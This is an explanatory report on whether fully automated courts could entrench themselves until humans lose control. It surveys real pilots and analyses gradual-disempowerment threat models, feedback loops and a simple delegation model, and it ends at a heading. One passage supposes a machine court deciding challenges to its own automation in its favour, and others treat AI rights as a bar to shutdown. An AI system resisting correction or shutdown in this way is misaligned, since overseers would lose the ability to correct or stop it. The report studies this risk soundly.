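# Automated justice and machine domination: whether courts run by machines would end human control, and whether human error stands in the way

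## What fully automated justice means and how far courts have gone

In fully automated justice, a machine issues binding legal decisions and no human decides the case, either at first instance or on appeal. Lawyers and programmers have tried to write statutes as computer code since the 1970s. The prospect came closer when courts began to use large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can draft a judgment. In 2025 and 2026, courts in the United States and the United Arab Emirates began testing such drafting tools, mostly to save time on heavy caseloads. Commentators disagree about whether people who hand their courts to machines could ever take them back.

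The claim is that if a state gave every judicial decision to machines, the handover would reinforce itself. Courts settle disputes about nearly everything in public life, and these would include disputes about the machines: whether a ministry may switch them off, who pays when they go wrong, and whether a statute that limits them is valid. Once machines decided those disputes too, each step of delegation (giving a machine the authority to decide, by law or by habit) would make the next more likely or harder to refuse. The process would end in loss of control, where humans can no longer change or stop what machines decide, and machines govern society as well as its courts.

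The reply is that humans write the machines' rules, pick their training data and set their goals, so human mistakes get into the system and are hard to remove. Someone may find this reassuring, expecting a machine with its makers' faults to keep failing in ways that force people to step in. But the same premise supports a darker conclusion, because people can go on obeying a court that is often wrong.

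Neither position has a single founding text, and no standard work appears to compare the two. A reader has to piece both together from research on AI risk, legal writing on automated decisions, and studies of how software has failed in public offices.

### A scale of delegation

People use "automated" for both a scheduling program and a robot judge, which are five steps apart, and this causes much of the confusion in this debate.

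1. Clerical automation. Software transcribes hearings, translates documents or schedules cases. It produces nothing about who should win.
2. Decision support. Software finds the law, summarises the file, predicts a defendant's behaviour or recommends an outcome. A judge decides and writes the decision.
3. Machine draft, human signature. Software writes the ruling, outcome included, and a judge edits and signs it.
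4. Machine decision, human appeal. Software issues an order that binds the parties unless one of them takes it to a human.
5. Machine decision, no human at all. Only this step is fully automated justice.

Lawyers often count drafting as decision support too, since a judge still signs the decision. The scale lists drafting separately because a judge who receives a finished draft sees a proposed outcome before forming a view.

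In law, the large gap is between steps three and four. Up to step three, an order has no force until a person signs it, so a law that requires a human judge allows the first three steps and forbids the other two. In practice the gap can be much narrower, because a judge who routinely signs every draft unread has delegated the decision without a statute authorizing it. Only experiments with judges can show how common that is. The steps describe tasks rather than whole courts, so one courthouse can use several of them at once.

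### Rules, scores and language models

Three quite different kinds of software do this work, and they go wrong in different ways.

The oldest method of automating legal decisions uses hand-written rules. A programmer turns a statute into a chain of conditions, which the program checks in order. Langford, in *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020), an essay on automated decisions and human rights, gives the example of the computer scientist Marek Sergot, who in the 1980s put the British Nationality Act into a program that led users through an ordered set of questions to a legal result. The same answers always lead to the same result, and anyone who can read the code can trace how the program reached it. But the program cannot handle a case that its programmer did not foresee.

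A risk score is a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Its builders use the records of past defendants to work out which features went together with reoffending, and give each feature a weight. For a new defendant, the software combines the weights into a probability or a band such as "high". Many American courts use one such product, COMPAS, in sentencing, and Langford describes the literature on whether it discriminates against African-American defendants as divided. A score applies no law, so somebody still has to decide what sentence should follow from it. Scores therefore stay at step two unless a legislature attaches a fixed consequence to them.

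A large language model learns from a large amount of text which words tend to follow which, instead of running on legal rules written by programmers. It composes an answer from that training and any documents the user supplies. This lets it work through several hundred pages of argument in ordinary English, which a program of hand-written rules cannot do, but it can also lead it to cite cases that do not exist. CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026) cites the researcher Damien Charlotin, who has documented hundreds of mistakes by litigants, lawyers and judges using AI, nearly 90 of them in California courts since August 2024.

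### What courts are trying out

England is at an early stage of automating its courts. The Crown Court, which tries the serious criminal cases of England and Wales, had a backlog of more than 80,000 cases earlier in 2026, according to Bicer (2026), writing for the Anadolu news agency. In the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, a press release of 9 June 2026, ministers announced AI legal assistants for research and case analysis, to be tested in controlled settings before any use in the Crown Court. The press release calls this a pilot, but New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) describes the assistants as "yet to be developed". Judges have firmer plans for a separate listing tool, which picks out cases ready for trial and groups similar hearings.

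Other countries have gone less far or further than this. In a short survey, the law firm HSF Kramer reports that Singapore's courts use AI to manage cases and translate documents in small claims, but not to decide or predict outcomes. Chinese courts have the "206 System", which checks evidence in criminal cases and proposes a sentencing range. In 2022, China's Supreme People's Court declared that AI would be fully part of the judicial process by 2030.

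In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court gave half a dozen civil judges access to Learned Hand, a program that helps draft rulings. It comes from a start-up of the same name and runs on language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings* (2026) reports that the program summarizes long motions, samples the judge's writing style and can draft a tentative ruling, the provisional decision a California judge prepares before hearing argument. Judges must review and edit the draft before they adopt it, but they have to tell the parties about it only if AI wrote the entire document.

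The first reports made the program's role in live judging seem clearer than it is. In May a court spokesperson told CalMatters that the tests use motions judges have already decided, and that the court is months if not years away from putting such a tool into service. But the contract, worth roughly $314,000, allows tests on live cases, and its roadmap covers the criminal, family and probate divisions, including motions to suppress evidence and petitions from people already convicted. The company says it tests for bias and accuracy but has published no results. Nathan Hochman, the county's district attorney, objected that even a human clerk's tentative view sways a judge who has not yet taken a position. Michigan has gone beyond testing. A spokesman for its Supreme Court told the Los Angeles Times that the court began using Learned Hand in the summer of 2025 to review applications for permission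 to appeal, in both criminal and civil cases.

Abu Dhabi plans to use AI throughout a case. The emirate's Judicial Department set out its AI platform on 28 July 2026, with a first phase due in September and 18 months for the full rollout, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi to launch world’s first AI judicial platform in September 2026* (2026). Some accounts, including HSF Kramer's, date the launch to that day in July, when officials had only discussed a work plan. The first phase launched on schedule. *Abu Dhabi Judicial Department launches first phase of Judicial AI Platform* (2026), published by the state news agency WAM on 28 September, describes a "Judicial Assistant" for prosecutors and the criminal courts. It analyses certain types of case, recommends a decision and drafts the judgment, with references to legislation and precedent. The recommendation does not bind the judge or prosecutor,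 who makes the final decision. Abu Dhabi therefore began with criminal law, which Los Angeles has so far kept out of its pilot. The account comes from the government and gives no figures on how often judges depart from the drafts.

The UAE's federal Ministry of Justice showed its own AI system at a United Nations congress on crime in Abu Dhabi. The system uses five AI agents, programs that each do one task and pass the result to the next. Gulf News' *UAE Ministry of Justice leads shift towards agentic AI* (2026) reports that they sort the file, link facts to evidence, collect the law, set out the judge's options, and write a preliminary judgment. The ministry counts seven stages and reserves two for judges alone. Gulf News' *UAE Justice Ministry to launch AI platform to cut case processing time* reports six agents instead of five. According to the ministry's figures in that article, its engineers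 trained the language model on more than 22,000 legal documents and tested it on 10,000 past case files, and the system cuts the review of a file from as much as 18 working days to two hours. A judge can save that much time only by relying on the machine's summary instead of reading the file. The ministry plans to extend the system across the federal courts once trials end later in 2026.

Private justice has put a drafting machine into regular service. In arbitration the parties agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and courts will normally enforce the award. The American Arbitration Association launched its "AI arbitrator" on 3 November 2025, as Sinnott, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, records. The tool takes only construction disputes that an arbitrator can settle on documents, and both sides must opt in. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) sets out the procedure:

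- The parties upload their claims, exhibits and legal authorities.
- The system, which the Association trained on more than 1,500 past construction awards, writes a summary of the case, and the parties comment on it.
- A human arbitrator reads the summary and the comments and confirms the structure of the legal analysis.
- The system writes the analysis and a draft award.
- The arbitrator reviews the draft, changes it where necessary and issues it.

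The American Arbitration Association (2025) calls the system's output a recommended award and denies that the system decides cases on its own. It claims savings of at least 35% in cost and 20 to 25% in time. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* reports that the Association says cases fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a saving of 40 to 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 25% figure.

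How much the human arbitrator must do is unsettled. The Association had published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator should review the submissions or the draft, according to Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?*, a lawyer's commentary from early 2026. If arbitrators approved drafts without reading them, the machine would in effect decide the cases. Courts have started to face this problem. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports a Canadian ruling that set aside an award because of overreliance on AI. The problem will matter more if the tool spreads. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) expects it to reach other types of dispute later in the year, and Bloomberg Government names consumer and employment law as eventual targets, fields where one side usually writes the contract that the other signs.

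### Orders that no human signs

A famous story, if true, would take a public court well beyond any of this. In March 2019 the magazine *Wired* reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a "robot judge" for small claims. Others repeated the report, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to Legal Cheek's *Baltic nation’s justice officials call on services of 28-year-old AI whizz*, the machine would decide claims under €7,000, and the loser could appeal to a human.

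Estonia's Ministry of Justice calls the *Wired* article misleading in *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) and states that the Estonian public sector never had such a project, or even the ambition for one. The law firm Ellex also reports in *Robot judge* that no AI judges are in use in the country.

The ministry did want to automate the payment order, a simple procedure for undisputed debts that accounted for around half of all Estonian civil cases. Court officials in a single department handled these cases, using software that already generated and sent the documents. Estonian procedure now appears to let that software issue the order as well, once it has verified that the statutory conditions are met. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the debtor can object. This is far from a robot judge, but the procedure itself has still run into trouble. ERR News' *Estonian courts stop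 processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges found it unsuitable for consumer credit, after the volume of cases revealed lenders who were ignoring the principles of responsible lending. In an ordinary civil case, the parties would have had to submit evidence.

Outside the courts, orders of this kind date back half a century. Langford notes that by 1972 Norway was calculating housing benefits by "fully automated legal decision-making". No judge was involved, but the result determined what the state legally owed a citizen.

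Abu Dhabi now does something similar within its judicial system, alongside the new platform. The Law Reporters' *ADID Expands AI Integration to Automate Key Judicial procedures, Notary Services* (2026) relays the Judicial Department's statement that several judicial and notary services run without human intervention. When a person pays a fine, the system can lift a search notice, cancel a travel ban or revoke an arrest warrant. It also processes enforcement requests, opens enforcement files in tenancy matters and pays out money to applicants. Revoking a warrant is a serious legal act, but here the software only checks whether someone has paid a fine that an earlier decision imposed.

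### Which step each system has reached

| System | Step | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crown Court listing tool, England and Wales | 1 | Judges plan to use it |
| Crown Court legal assistants, England and Wales | 2 | Announced in June, not then developed |
| Learned Hand, Los Angeles | 3 | Pilot; the court says on decided motions only |
| Judicial Assistant, Abu Dhabi | 3 | First phase launched on 28 September |
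| Federal Ministry of Justice agents, UAE | 3 | In trials |
| AI arbitrator, American Arbitration Association | 3 | In service since November 2025, by consent |
| Payment orders, Estonia | 4 | Undisputed debts only |
| Automated enforcement and notary services, Abu Dhabi | 4 or 5 | In service for routine orders |
| Housing benefits, Norway | 4 or 5 | From 1972, outside the courts |

None of these courts has reached the last step in a contested case. Abu Dhabi's automated services come nearest. They stand at step four if someone whose payment the system fails to register can reach an official with power to correct the record, but The Law Reporters mention no such route. In the table, only software that checks simple conditions acts without a human signature, and software that can weigh an argument and write a judgment still needs one. For the claim about machine rule to come true, a court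 would have to let the more capable software act without that signature.

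## The view that automated courts would strengthen their own hold until humans lose control

Some writers expect courts to eventually drop the human signature and then be unable to bring it back. This worry predates the software. On 28 December 1948, the newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle about a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine. Dubarle was a Dominican friar and, according to Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique*, a philosopher trained in mathematical logic. He was reviewing *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener had published two months earlier. Triclot (2010) recalls in *La machine à gouverner* that the world then had hardly any computers worth the name, and France had none.

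Dubarle imagined a machine that gathers figures on production, markets and average human psychology, and works out from them what will probably happen and what the state should do. He borrowed his terms from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game. It could offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation, and would never need to use force. Dubarle said this arrangement would be stable if either a skilled player kept the mass of people ignorant, or people had enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a few privileged players for the sake of a quiet life. The modern argument starts from the second condition, in which people consent to delegate their decisions.

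Wiener quoted Dubarle's article at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* but accepted only half of it. He thought the machine "far too crude and imperfect" to take control of anyone on its own. He feared instead that a person or group would use it to control everyone else, which is a separate concern about power between people. But his reassurance about the machine depended on its limits. He wrote that its inability to cope with the range of human situations had saved people "so far", and he warned that a machine that learns will not necessarily decide as its owners would have. Software that drafts rulings is not crude in the way Wiener had in mind, so his answer to Dubarle is less reassuring now than it was then.

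### The argument without a clever machine

Recent versions of this view don't require a machine that is unusually intelligent or wants power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence as AI replaces them in many small steps. It argues that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without people. The second reason matters more than most of us notice, because institutions have always needed people. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers, clerks and judges, and any of them can stall or refuse an order. If machines do their work, the state has less reason to care about them. Their votes also count for less, because they have little labour or tax revenue left to withhold.

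The paper's nearest real case is the rentier state, a government funded by oil or similar income that depends less on its taxpayers, who then take less part in politics. The comparison is fair but concerns money. The paper presents an argument about incentives but no measurements, and only a few paragraphs are about courts.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, makes a harsher version of this argument under the heading "Erosion of Control". It argues that companies that keep human managers lose to companies that let AI decide, and that competitors then need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as unthinkable as switching off the power grid. Each step saves time or money and looks sensible at the time. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes much the same process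 in an economy that ends up running itself.

Both papers are about firms and armies, and their argument relies on competition, which does not apply very well to courts. Cases pile up at a slow court instead of going elsewhere, as a slow company's customers would. The American law professor Crootof (2019) argues in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* that share trading and cyber defence may need reactions faster than any human's, whereas a trial can pause until someone has sorted out the problem. If courts are to hand over more and more decisions, the pressure to do so must come from something other than competition.

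### Backlogs, and judges who lose practice

The pressure to automate courts would most likely come from backlogs. Human judges take years to train, decide slowly and retire. Crootof lists what attracts people to software: it is cheap, fast and consistent, and a court can run as many copies as it likes. These advantages would appeal to a court with a backlog like the Crown Court's. Kulveit and colleagues add that software officials do not take bribes, build up a following or refuse on grounds of conscience. A government that finds its judges troublesome may therefore want to replace them even without a backlog.

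The savings from automation become self-reinforcing only when cheaper decisions bring in more cases. If creditors can get an order in minutes, they will seek orders in disputes they would once have let go, and after some years the court will have more cases than its human judges could ever have handled. (Estonia's payment orders show how large a share of cases a quick procedure can take.) Returning to human judges would then mean either hiring several times as many as before or turning people away.

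It would also mean finding people who can still do the job. Crootof's evidence for "skill fade" comes from aviation, where pilots became worse at interpreting unusual readings and keeping track of their own position after autopilots arrived. She has no measurements of judges, though the comparison is reasonable for a judge who reads a summary instead of the file. She also expects judges to lean towards the software's answer if they are criticised only for departing from it. Experiments can settle how far judges defer.

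Crootof adopts the idea of two other legal scholars, Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman, that judging will lose its appeal once it consists mostly of applying fixed rules, so that different people will apply for the post. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar effect in the wider economy, which they call anticipatory disinvestment. When people expect machines to take over a task, they stop training for it before the machines are ready. In courts, expectation alone can start this part of the loop, because a ministry that expects good software in ten years has a reason to appoint fewer judges today. In ten years it is short of judges, and the shortage is a reason to use the software even if the software is not good.

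### Rulings that feed later rulings

The argument so far would apply to any profession. Courts differ because judges base their decisions partly on earlier ones. In *Nevermore Algorithmic Justice*, Krištofík (2024) expects that fully automating this process would lead to a "functional freeze" of the law.

He starts from the view that vagueness in legal language is useful. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a rule against vehicles in a park. Lawmakers cannot list every future vehicle, so they use a loose word and leave courts to decide later whether it covers a mobility scooter. Courts also use this looseness to keep up with changes in society. The European Court of Human Rights has changed its reading of "marriage" in cases about same-sex couples, although the word in the Convention has not changed.

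A machine-learning system finds patterns in past decisions and applies them to new ones. Until a court changes its reading of a word, past decisions contain only the old reading, so the system will keep producing it. Once the machine makes every new ruling, its designers have no other new rulings to train the next version on, and the training data fills with more examples of the old reading. The statutes remain in force and lawyers can still cite them, but their interpretation no longer changes.

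Crootof reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She uses "technological-legal lock-in" to describe the new kind of permanence that rules gain when someone translates them into software. She writes mainly about courts where humans and machines work together, but adds in a note that the worry applies at least as strongly where no human takes part. The common law, the body of law that judges in England and America have built up case by case, changes through small departures that nobody notices at the time. Judges pick up new attitudes from the people around them, and younger judges replace them when they retire. Software doesn't adapt unless somebody pays to retrain it. Changing it may prove as hard as changing a statute, since suppliers, officials and lobby groups all get used to the version they have. People can read a statute and argue about it, but they may never notice a rule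 that exists only as a setting in a program.

The rule that gets locked in may be an accident, too. Crootof cites an experiment in which groups of programmers wrote software to enforce New York's speed limits. Those whom the researchers told to follow the letter of the law produced programs that issued, for the same driving, an average of about 498 tickets. Those who had to follow its intent produced an average of 1.5. A police force that installs either program has adopted a reading of the law that no legislature debated. (Crootof opens her article with Estonia's supposed robot judge, but nothing in the argument depends on it.)

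The freeze is less certain than Krištofík makes it sound. He concedes in a note that designers could give recent cases more weight than old ones. A language model can also use documents that the user supplies, so a clerk could give it a new statute or a ruling from an international court without retraining it. Winter, in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, doubts that judges are better than software at following social change. A judge learns about society from a few newspapers and a narrow circle of acquaintances, while software can learn from far more sources. These remedies work, but each needs a person who notices that the law has fallen behind and has the authority to act. Automation would therefore freeze the law only if people also neglected it, and the earlier steps in the loop make that neglect likely.

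### An urn that fills itself

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact form to the claim that a system can confirm its own input. It does so for software that tells police where to patrol, such as PredPol, which learns from records of past incidents. Kristian Lum and William Isaac had already simulated PredPol on drug crime in Oakland and found that it kept sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true level of crime there.

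The model has one officer, two areas and an urn of balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in area A, and black balls for recorded crimes in area B. Each morning someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer comes across a crime there, someone adds another ball of the same colour to the urn. Otherwise the urn stays the same. The whole result follows from the fact that officers cannot find crime in an area when they are not there.

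Suppose first that both areas have the same amount of crime. In the long run, the split of patrols settles at a random value instead of matching the equal crime rates, and the probability of each value depends only on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a final split of 90 to 10 is as likely as 50 to 50.

Now let a visit to A turn up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. The right answer is to send 48% of patrols to A. Ensign and colleagues prove that the urn will settle on B completely, with probability 1, and that A will end up with no share at all. To see why, start from an urn that is half red. The next ball to go in will be red with probability

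0.5 × 0.10 / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.11) = 47.6%,

which is slightly less than the half that red already has. Red's share therefore tends to slip, the officer visits A less often, and the calculation repeats from a lower starting point. It does not stop at the correct 48%, because at every share the chance of a new red ball is a little below the share itself. A difference of one percentage point in crime becomes a difference of everything in policing.

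Real police forces also hear about crime from residents, who call whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues add these reports and find that they weaken the runaway effect without removing it. The size of the reduction depends on the reports' weight in the data. For the same two crime rates, their formula gives the following results, and the correct share is again 48%.

| Weight of residents' reports in the data | Final share of patrols for area A |
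|---|---|
| 50% | 46% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 1% | 9% |
| None | 0% |

A moderate amount of outside information almost eliminates the problem, which returns in full only as that information disappears. The paper also shows that a builder who knows about the loop can change the software's inputs so that it learns the true rates.

Courts have the same gap in their records. Ensign and colleagues note that software that predicts reoffending learns only from prisoners who were released. If a bail program recommends jail for a certain kind of defendant, nobody will find out whether many of them would have stayed out of trouble, and the next version of the program will have no data to make it more lenient. The comparison fits rulings on points of law less well, because there is no equivalent of a crime rate for the court to discover. But human judgments on appeal and rulings from countries that kept their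 judges would, like the telephone call from a resident, add information to the record that had not passed through the machine. A fully automated system has no human appeals, so its lawyers would have to rely on foreign rulings for that information.

### Law that people cannot apply, and a court that hears its own case

The law can only get so complicated while human judges have to apply it. Kulveit and colleagues expect this limit to disappear. At first, politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law is. Later, the rules might become so suited to machines that citizens would need a machine's help to find out what the law requires. Anyone who then wanted to bring back human judges would first have to simplify the law, and would need a machine to explain it to them before they could.

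Winter's article suggests a second way to the same result. He expects legislatures to distrust a court without people in it, and to write increasingly specific rules to leave it as little room for judgment as they can. This is a sensible way to control a machine, but it also makes the statute book too long and detailed for any human judge to manage, which strengthens the case for keeping the machine.

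This prediction seems to conflict with the prediction that law would freeze, since one has law changing too much and the other too little. Both could be true if the rules multiplied while the pattern of who wins stayed the same, but nobody has shown that law would behave this way. The conflict hardly matters for the self-reinforcing loop, because a judge who returned after twenty years would be out of practice with either kind of law.

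The last step in the argument applies only to courts, because they would rule on challenges to their own automation. Suppose a parliament decides to return half of all cases to human judges. The software supplier sues for breach of contract, litigants whose cases will now take two years instead of two days claim a right to a prompt hearing, and someone argues that the statute is unconstitutional. Under fully automated justice, the machine decides all three disputes. It could decide them in its own favour without any wish to survive, just by continuing the pattern of the many past rulings it learned from, which treat automated decisions as valid and prompt justice as a right.

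Under an old legal rule, nobody may judge their own case. A human judge who has an interest in a case can step aside for a colleague, but a machine judge's colleagues would be copies with the same interest. Crootof adds in a note that if people cannot identify the errors in machine rulings, those rulings may become impossible to appeal in practice. Automated courts would also hear claims that AI systems have rights. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* raises the possibility that some people will come to believe AI systems deserve rights, and that switching them off will no longer be acceptable.

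A constitution could stop automated courts from strengthening their own hold with a simple rule that reserves every dispute about the machines for a small panel of human judges. The system would then no longer be fully automated, and the judges would need to have kept up their skills. But this panel would do more to preserve human control than a large number of human judges hearing parking cases.

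### What the loop needs in order to run to the end

A self-reinforcing loop can eventually stop. Rumours, for example, spread faster as more people repeat them but still fail to reach everyone. A small model helps show what else the argument requires. The model is an illustration invented for this report, and its numbers are assumptions.

Let q be the share of decisions that machines make, r the yearly pull towards automation, and b the rate at which people take decisions back each year. Then

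dq/dt = rq(1 − q) − bq.

The first term is the loop. It grows with q, because each delegation makes the next more likely, and shrinks as the supply of human decisions, 1 − q, runs out. The second term is the brake. With r = 0.5 and b = 0.1, the share rises until the two terms are equal, which happens when 0.5(1 − q) = 0.1, or q = 80%. It then stays at that level, so one decision in five remains with a human indefinitely, even though the reinforcement has not weakened.

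Now suppose that the brake depends on the people still working in the courts. They are the ones who know how to decide a case by hand and can recognise a bad ruling when they see one, so as they leave, fewer decisions come back. The simplest way to write this is b = 0.1(1 − q). The equation becomes

dq/dt = 0.4q(1 − q),

and nothing stops the share before 100%. Starting from 5%, it passes the halfway mark after ln(19)/0.4 years, or about 7.4.

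| Years from the start | Machine share, constant brake | Machine share, weakening brake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 26% | 28% |
| 10 | 63% | 74% |
| 15 | 77% | 96% |
| 20 | 80% | 99% |

Reinforcement alone therefore does not bring a total loss of control. The brake on automation must also weaken as automation advances. The backlog and the training data mostly drive the first term of the equation, reinforcement, while lost practice, unreadable law and the self-judging court weaken the second, the brake. Those last three factors matter most for judging whether the pessimists are right.

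The rate at which people take decisions back from machines is a better sign of whether a court is heading for full automation than the share of cases automated, at least early on. After five years, the automated shares of the two courts in the table differ by two percentage points, a gap no ministry's statistics could reliably detect, although one court is heading for a stable mixture and the other for full automation. In the second court, the rate at which people take decisions back has fallen to 0.5% a year by the time the machines' share reaches 95%.

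Even a weak brake can stop the share short of 100%. If the brake in the weakening version keeps a small fixed part, say 0.02 a year from a rule that does not depend on who works in the courts, the share stops at 95%. Whether the remaining 5% matters depends on which cases it includes. A human court that hears only challenges to the machines could matter even though it would barely change q.

### Resistance, delay and the other branches of government

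The model treats the brake as a number, and some critics would say that this is the whole school's mistake. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique of gradual scenarios, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that these scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse, so societies slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition. In real societies, people organise, strike, vote governments out and refuse things because someone is pushing them. By "social singularity" he means a break in social life caused by the expectation of advanced AI, before the AI itself arrives. This is a useful counterweight to the idea of anticipatory disinvestment, because if expecting machine judges can discourage people from becoming judges, it can also lead them to protest.

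Estonia already provides a modest example. Its courts stopped processing payment orders for payday loans, so decisions went back from the quick procedure to the ordinary one, which is what b stands for. But human judges noticed the irresponsible lending, and they had an ordinary procedure to go back to. The case supports Jedlička's view that the brake exists, but also his opponents' view that it depends on having such judges and such a procedure.

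Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and stop it. They answer that companies profiting from automation will spend their growing wealth on politics and public opinion, weakening the institutions that might have restrained them. This is plausible, but again unmeasured. Jedlička offers historical parallels that he himself calls mainly heuristic. Neither side can say how strong the resistance would be, and in the model the outcome depends on that strength. If resistance starts out stronger than the pull towards automation, automation dies away even in the version where resistance weakens.

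Another objection is that courts adopt new technology slowly. The slow start in Los Angeles and England supports this. Winter cites a survey in which legal scholars estimated AI's role in judicial decisions at under 10% today and, on average, almost 30% in 25 years. Fitting the second version of the model to a rise from 10% to 30% over that period gives a net pull of about 0.054 a year instead of 0.4. At that rate, machines would take about 55 years to go from 5% of decisions to half.

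That delay is valuable, because a legislature could correct its course a dozen times in 55 years. But a slower change still leads to the same outcome. If both r and b fall to a tenth of their values, the share still ends up at 80% with a constant brake and at 100% with a weakening one. A slow change may even be harder to resist, since few people would remember how courts worked before it began. The objection works against predictions of machine rule within a decade, but most of the writers discussed here don't make that prediction.

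A more damaging reply accepts the argument's claims about the courts but denies that humans would therefore lose control. A country with automated courts need not have an automated army or parliament. A court commands no troops, and it depends on police officers to carry out its orders, on officials to respect them, and on the legislature for its budget. If the police, officials and legislators are still human, they can refuse to obey the machine, amend the law it applies or cut off its electricity.

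Defenders of the claim answer that courts check the other branches. An independent judge can declare a statute void, free a prisoner whom the police arrested unlawfully, or tell a government that it may not replace its officials with software. Without such judges, automating the next institution would meet less resistance than automating the courts did. Winter discusses a related argument from a scholar named Michaels, who thinks that the legal profession would wither without human judges to persuade, and that nobody would then follow the law closely enough to raise the alarm about abuses of power. Winter is not convinced, and suggests that public attention might move to lawmaking, where it could do more good. But he agrees that judicial independence would suffer.

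In Winter's account, automated courts lose power to politicians, and machines do not end up in charge. He considers "advanced artificial judicial intelligence", a system at least as good as humans at everything judging requires, though not necessarily at anything else. He argues that a court without human judges loses democratic legitimacy, which the legislature takes as a reason to narrow the court's discretion. People who dislike a ruling blame the politicians who wrote the rules or chose the system, so even well-meaning politicians have a motive to tighten their control. Power moves from the courts to the legislature, and perhaps to the executive. Winter warns that an AI-based judiciary could contribute to digital authoritarianism, but people would still run such a government.

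The reply that courts are a check is therefore correct, but it doesn't show that machines would take control. Removing the check would free whoever it restrained, which at first would be a human government. For machines to rule, the army, the police and the legislature would each have to go through a self-reinforcing loop of their own. Armies face competitive pressure that courts don't, so *Superintelligence Strategy* may be right that they would. Automating the courts would not cause this, but would only remove one of the institutions that might have blocked it.

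## The view that human builders leave errors that cannot all be removed

People who doubt that machine courts would lead to machine rule often point to the mistakes of the people who build them. In steps, their reply runs as follows:

1. Humans design the systems that decide cases.
2. Humans make mistakes when they design things.
3. No method finds every mistake in a large system.
4. So the systems will always contain mistakes.
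5. So machines will not dominate people.

To be dominated is to be subject to a power that can interfere with you at will and that you cannot hold to account. Steps 1 to 3 support step 4, but step 5 does not follow from it, since people may go on obeying a flawed system. The reply needs another premise to connect mistakes with weakness. Which premise is believable depends partly on what sort of mistake survives, and on whether step 3 is true. (Step 1 is less secure than it used to be, since AI systems now write some of the code.)

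### Where the mistakes come from

Some mistakes enter when a programmer turns a statute into code. Suppose a statute gives a benefit to people "65 or under" and the programmer types "under 65". The system will refuse every applicant aged exactly 65, though no legislature voted to exclude them. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), an article on software in American government, describes how programmers put wrong rules into public benefits systems, mostly by mistake or through inattention. The systems then cut, refused or ended people's benefits without explanation.

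Newer software may have no written rule to check. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, mentions a state agency that claims its AI "taught itself" the state's eligibility rules. If so, an official who wants to check the age limit the AI applies cannot look it up in the code. She has to enter imaginary applicants aged 64, 65 and 66 and compare the results.

Other mistakes come from words that have no exact meaning. Suppose a tenancy law lets a landlord enter a flat after "reasonable notice". A judge would accept ten minutes for a burst pipe, and might think a week too short if the tenant is in hospital. A programmer who writes rules needs a number, say 24 hours, which is wrong in both cases. She can add exceptions for pipes and hospitals but, as with Hart's vehicles in the park, she cannot list every exception. A more careful programmer couldn't either, so this kind of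 error has little to do with carelessness.

A large language model does not need the number, because it imitates how people have used the word. But training produces errors of its own. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports a small test in which three popular models were asked for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. None gave the correct title or year. Training text inevitably contains errors and half-truths, but the paper shows that a model would produce errors even if every sentence in the text were true.

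The proof uses the mathematics of learning theory, and a simplified case gives the idea. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If the training text never mentions the date, a model can only guess, and it will be wrong about 364 times in 365. Now let a fifth of the questions concern birthdays that the text leaves out. A model that always answers must then expect an error rate of at least

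0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9%,

however clean the text and however long the training. This is a lower bound, a floor that better training on the same text cannot break through. The analysis in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also covers models that search for documents before they answer, so a court tool that looks up cases does not escape it.

The model could avoid these errors by outputting "I don't know". A court has less freedom to withhold an answer. When the facts are unclear, it can rule against the side that had to prove them, but it cannot refuse to decide a case on the ground that it does not know the law.

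The definition of an error raises a further difficulty for courts. *Innovation* (2026) adopts a framework from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is whatever belongs to the body of documents behind the training text. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only if it can produce statements that are absent from Wikipedia. The definition makes the mathematics possible, but under it a model trained on past judgments makes no error when it repeats a judgment that was wrong.

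### Twenty-seven programs for one job

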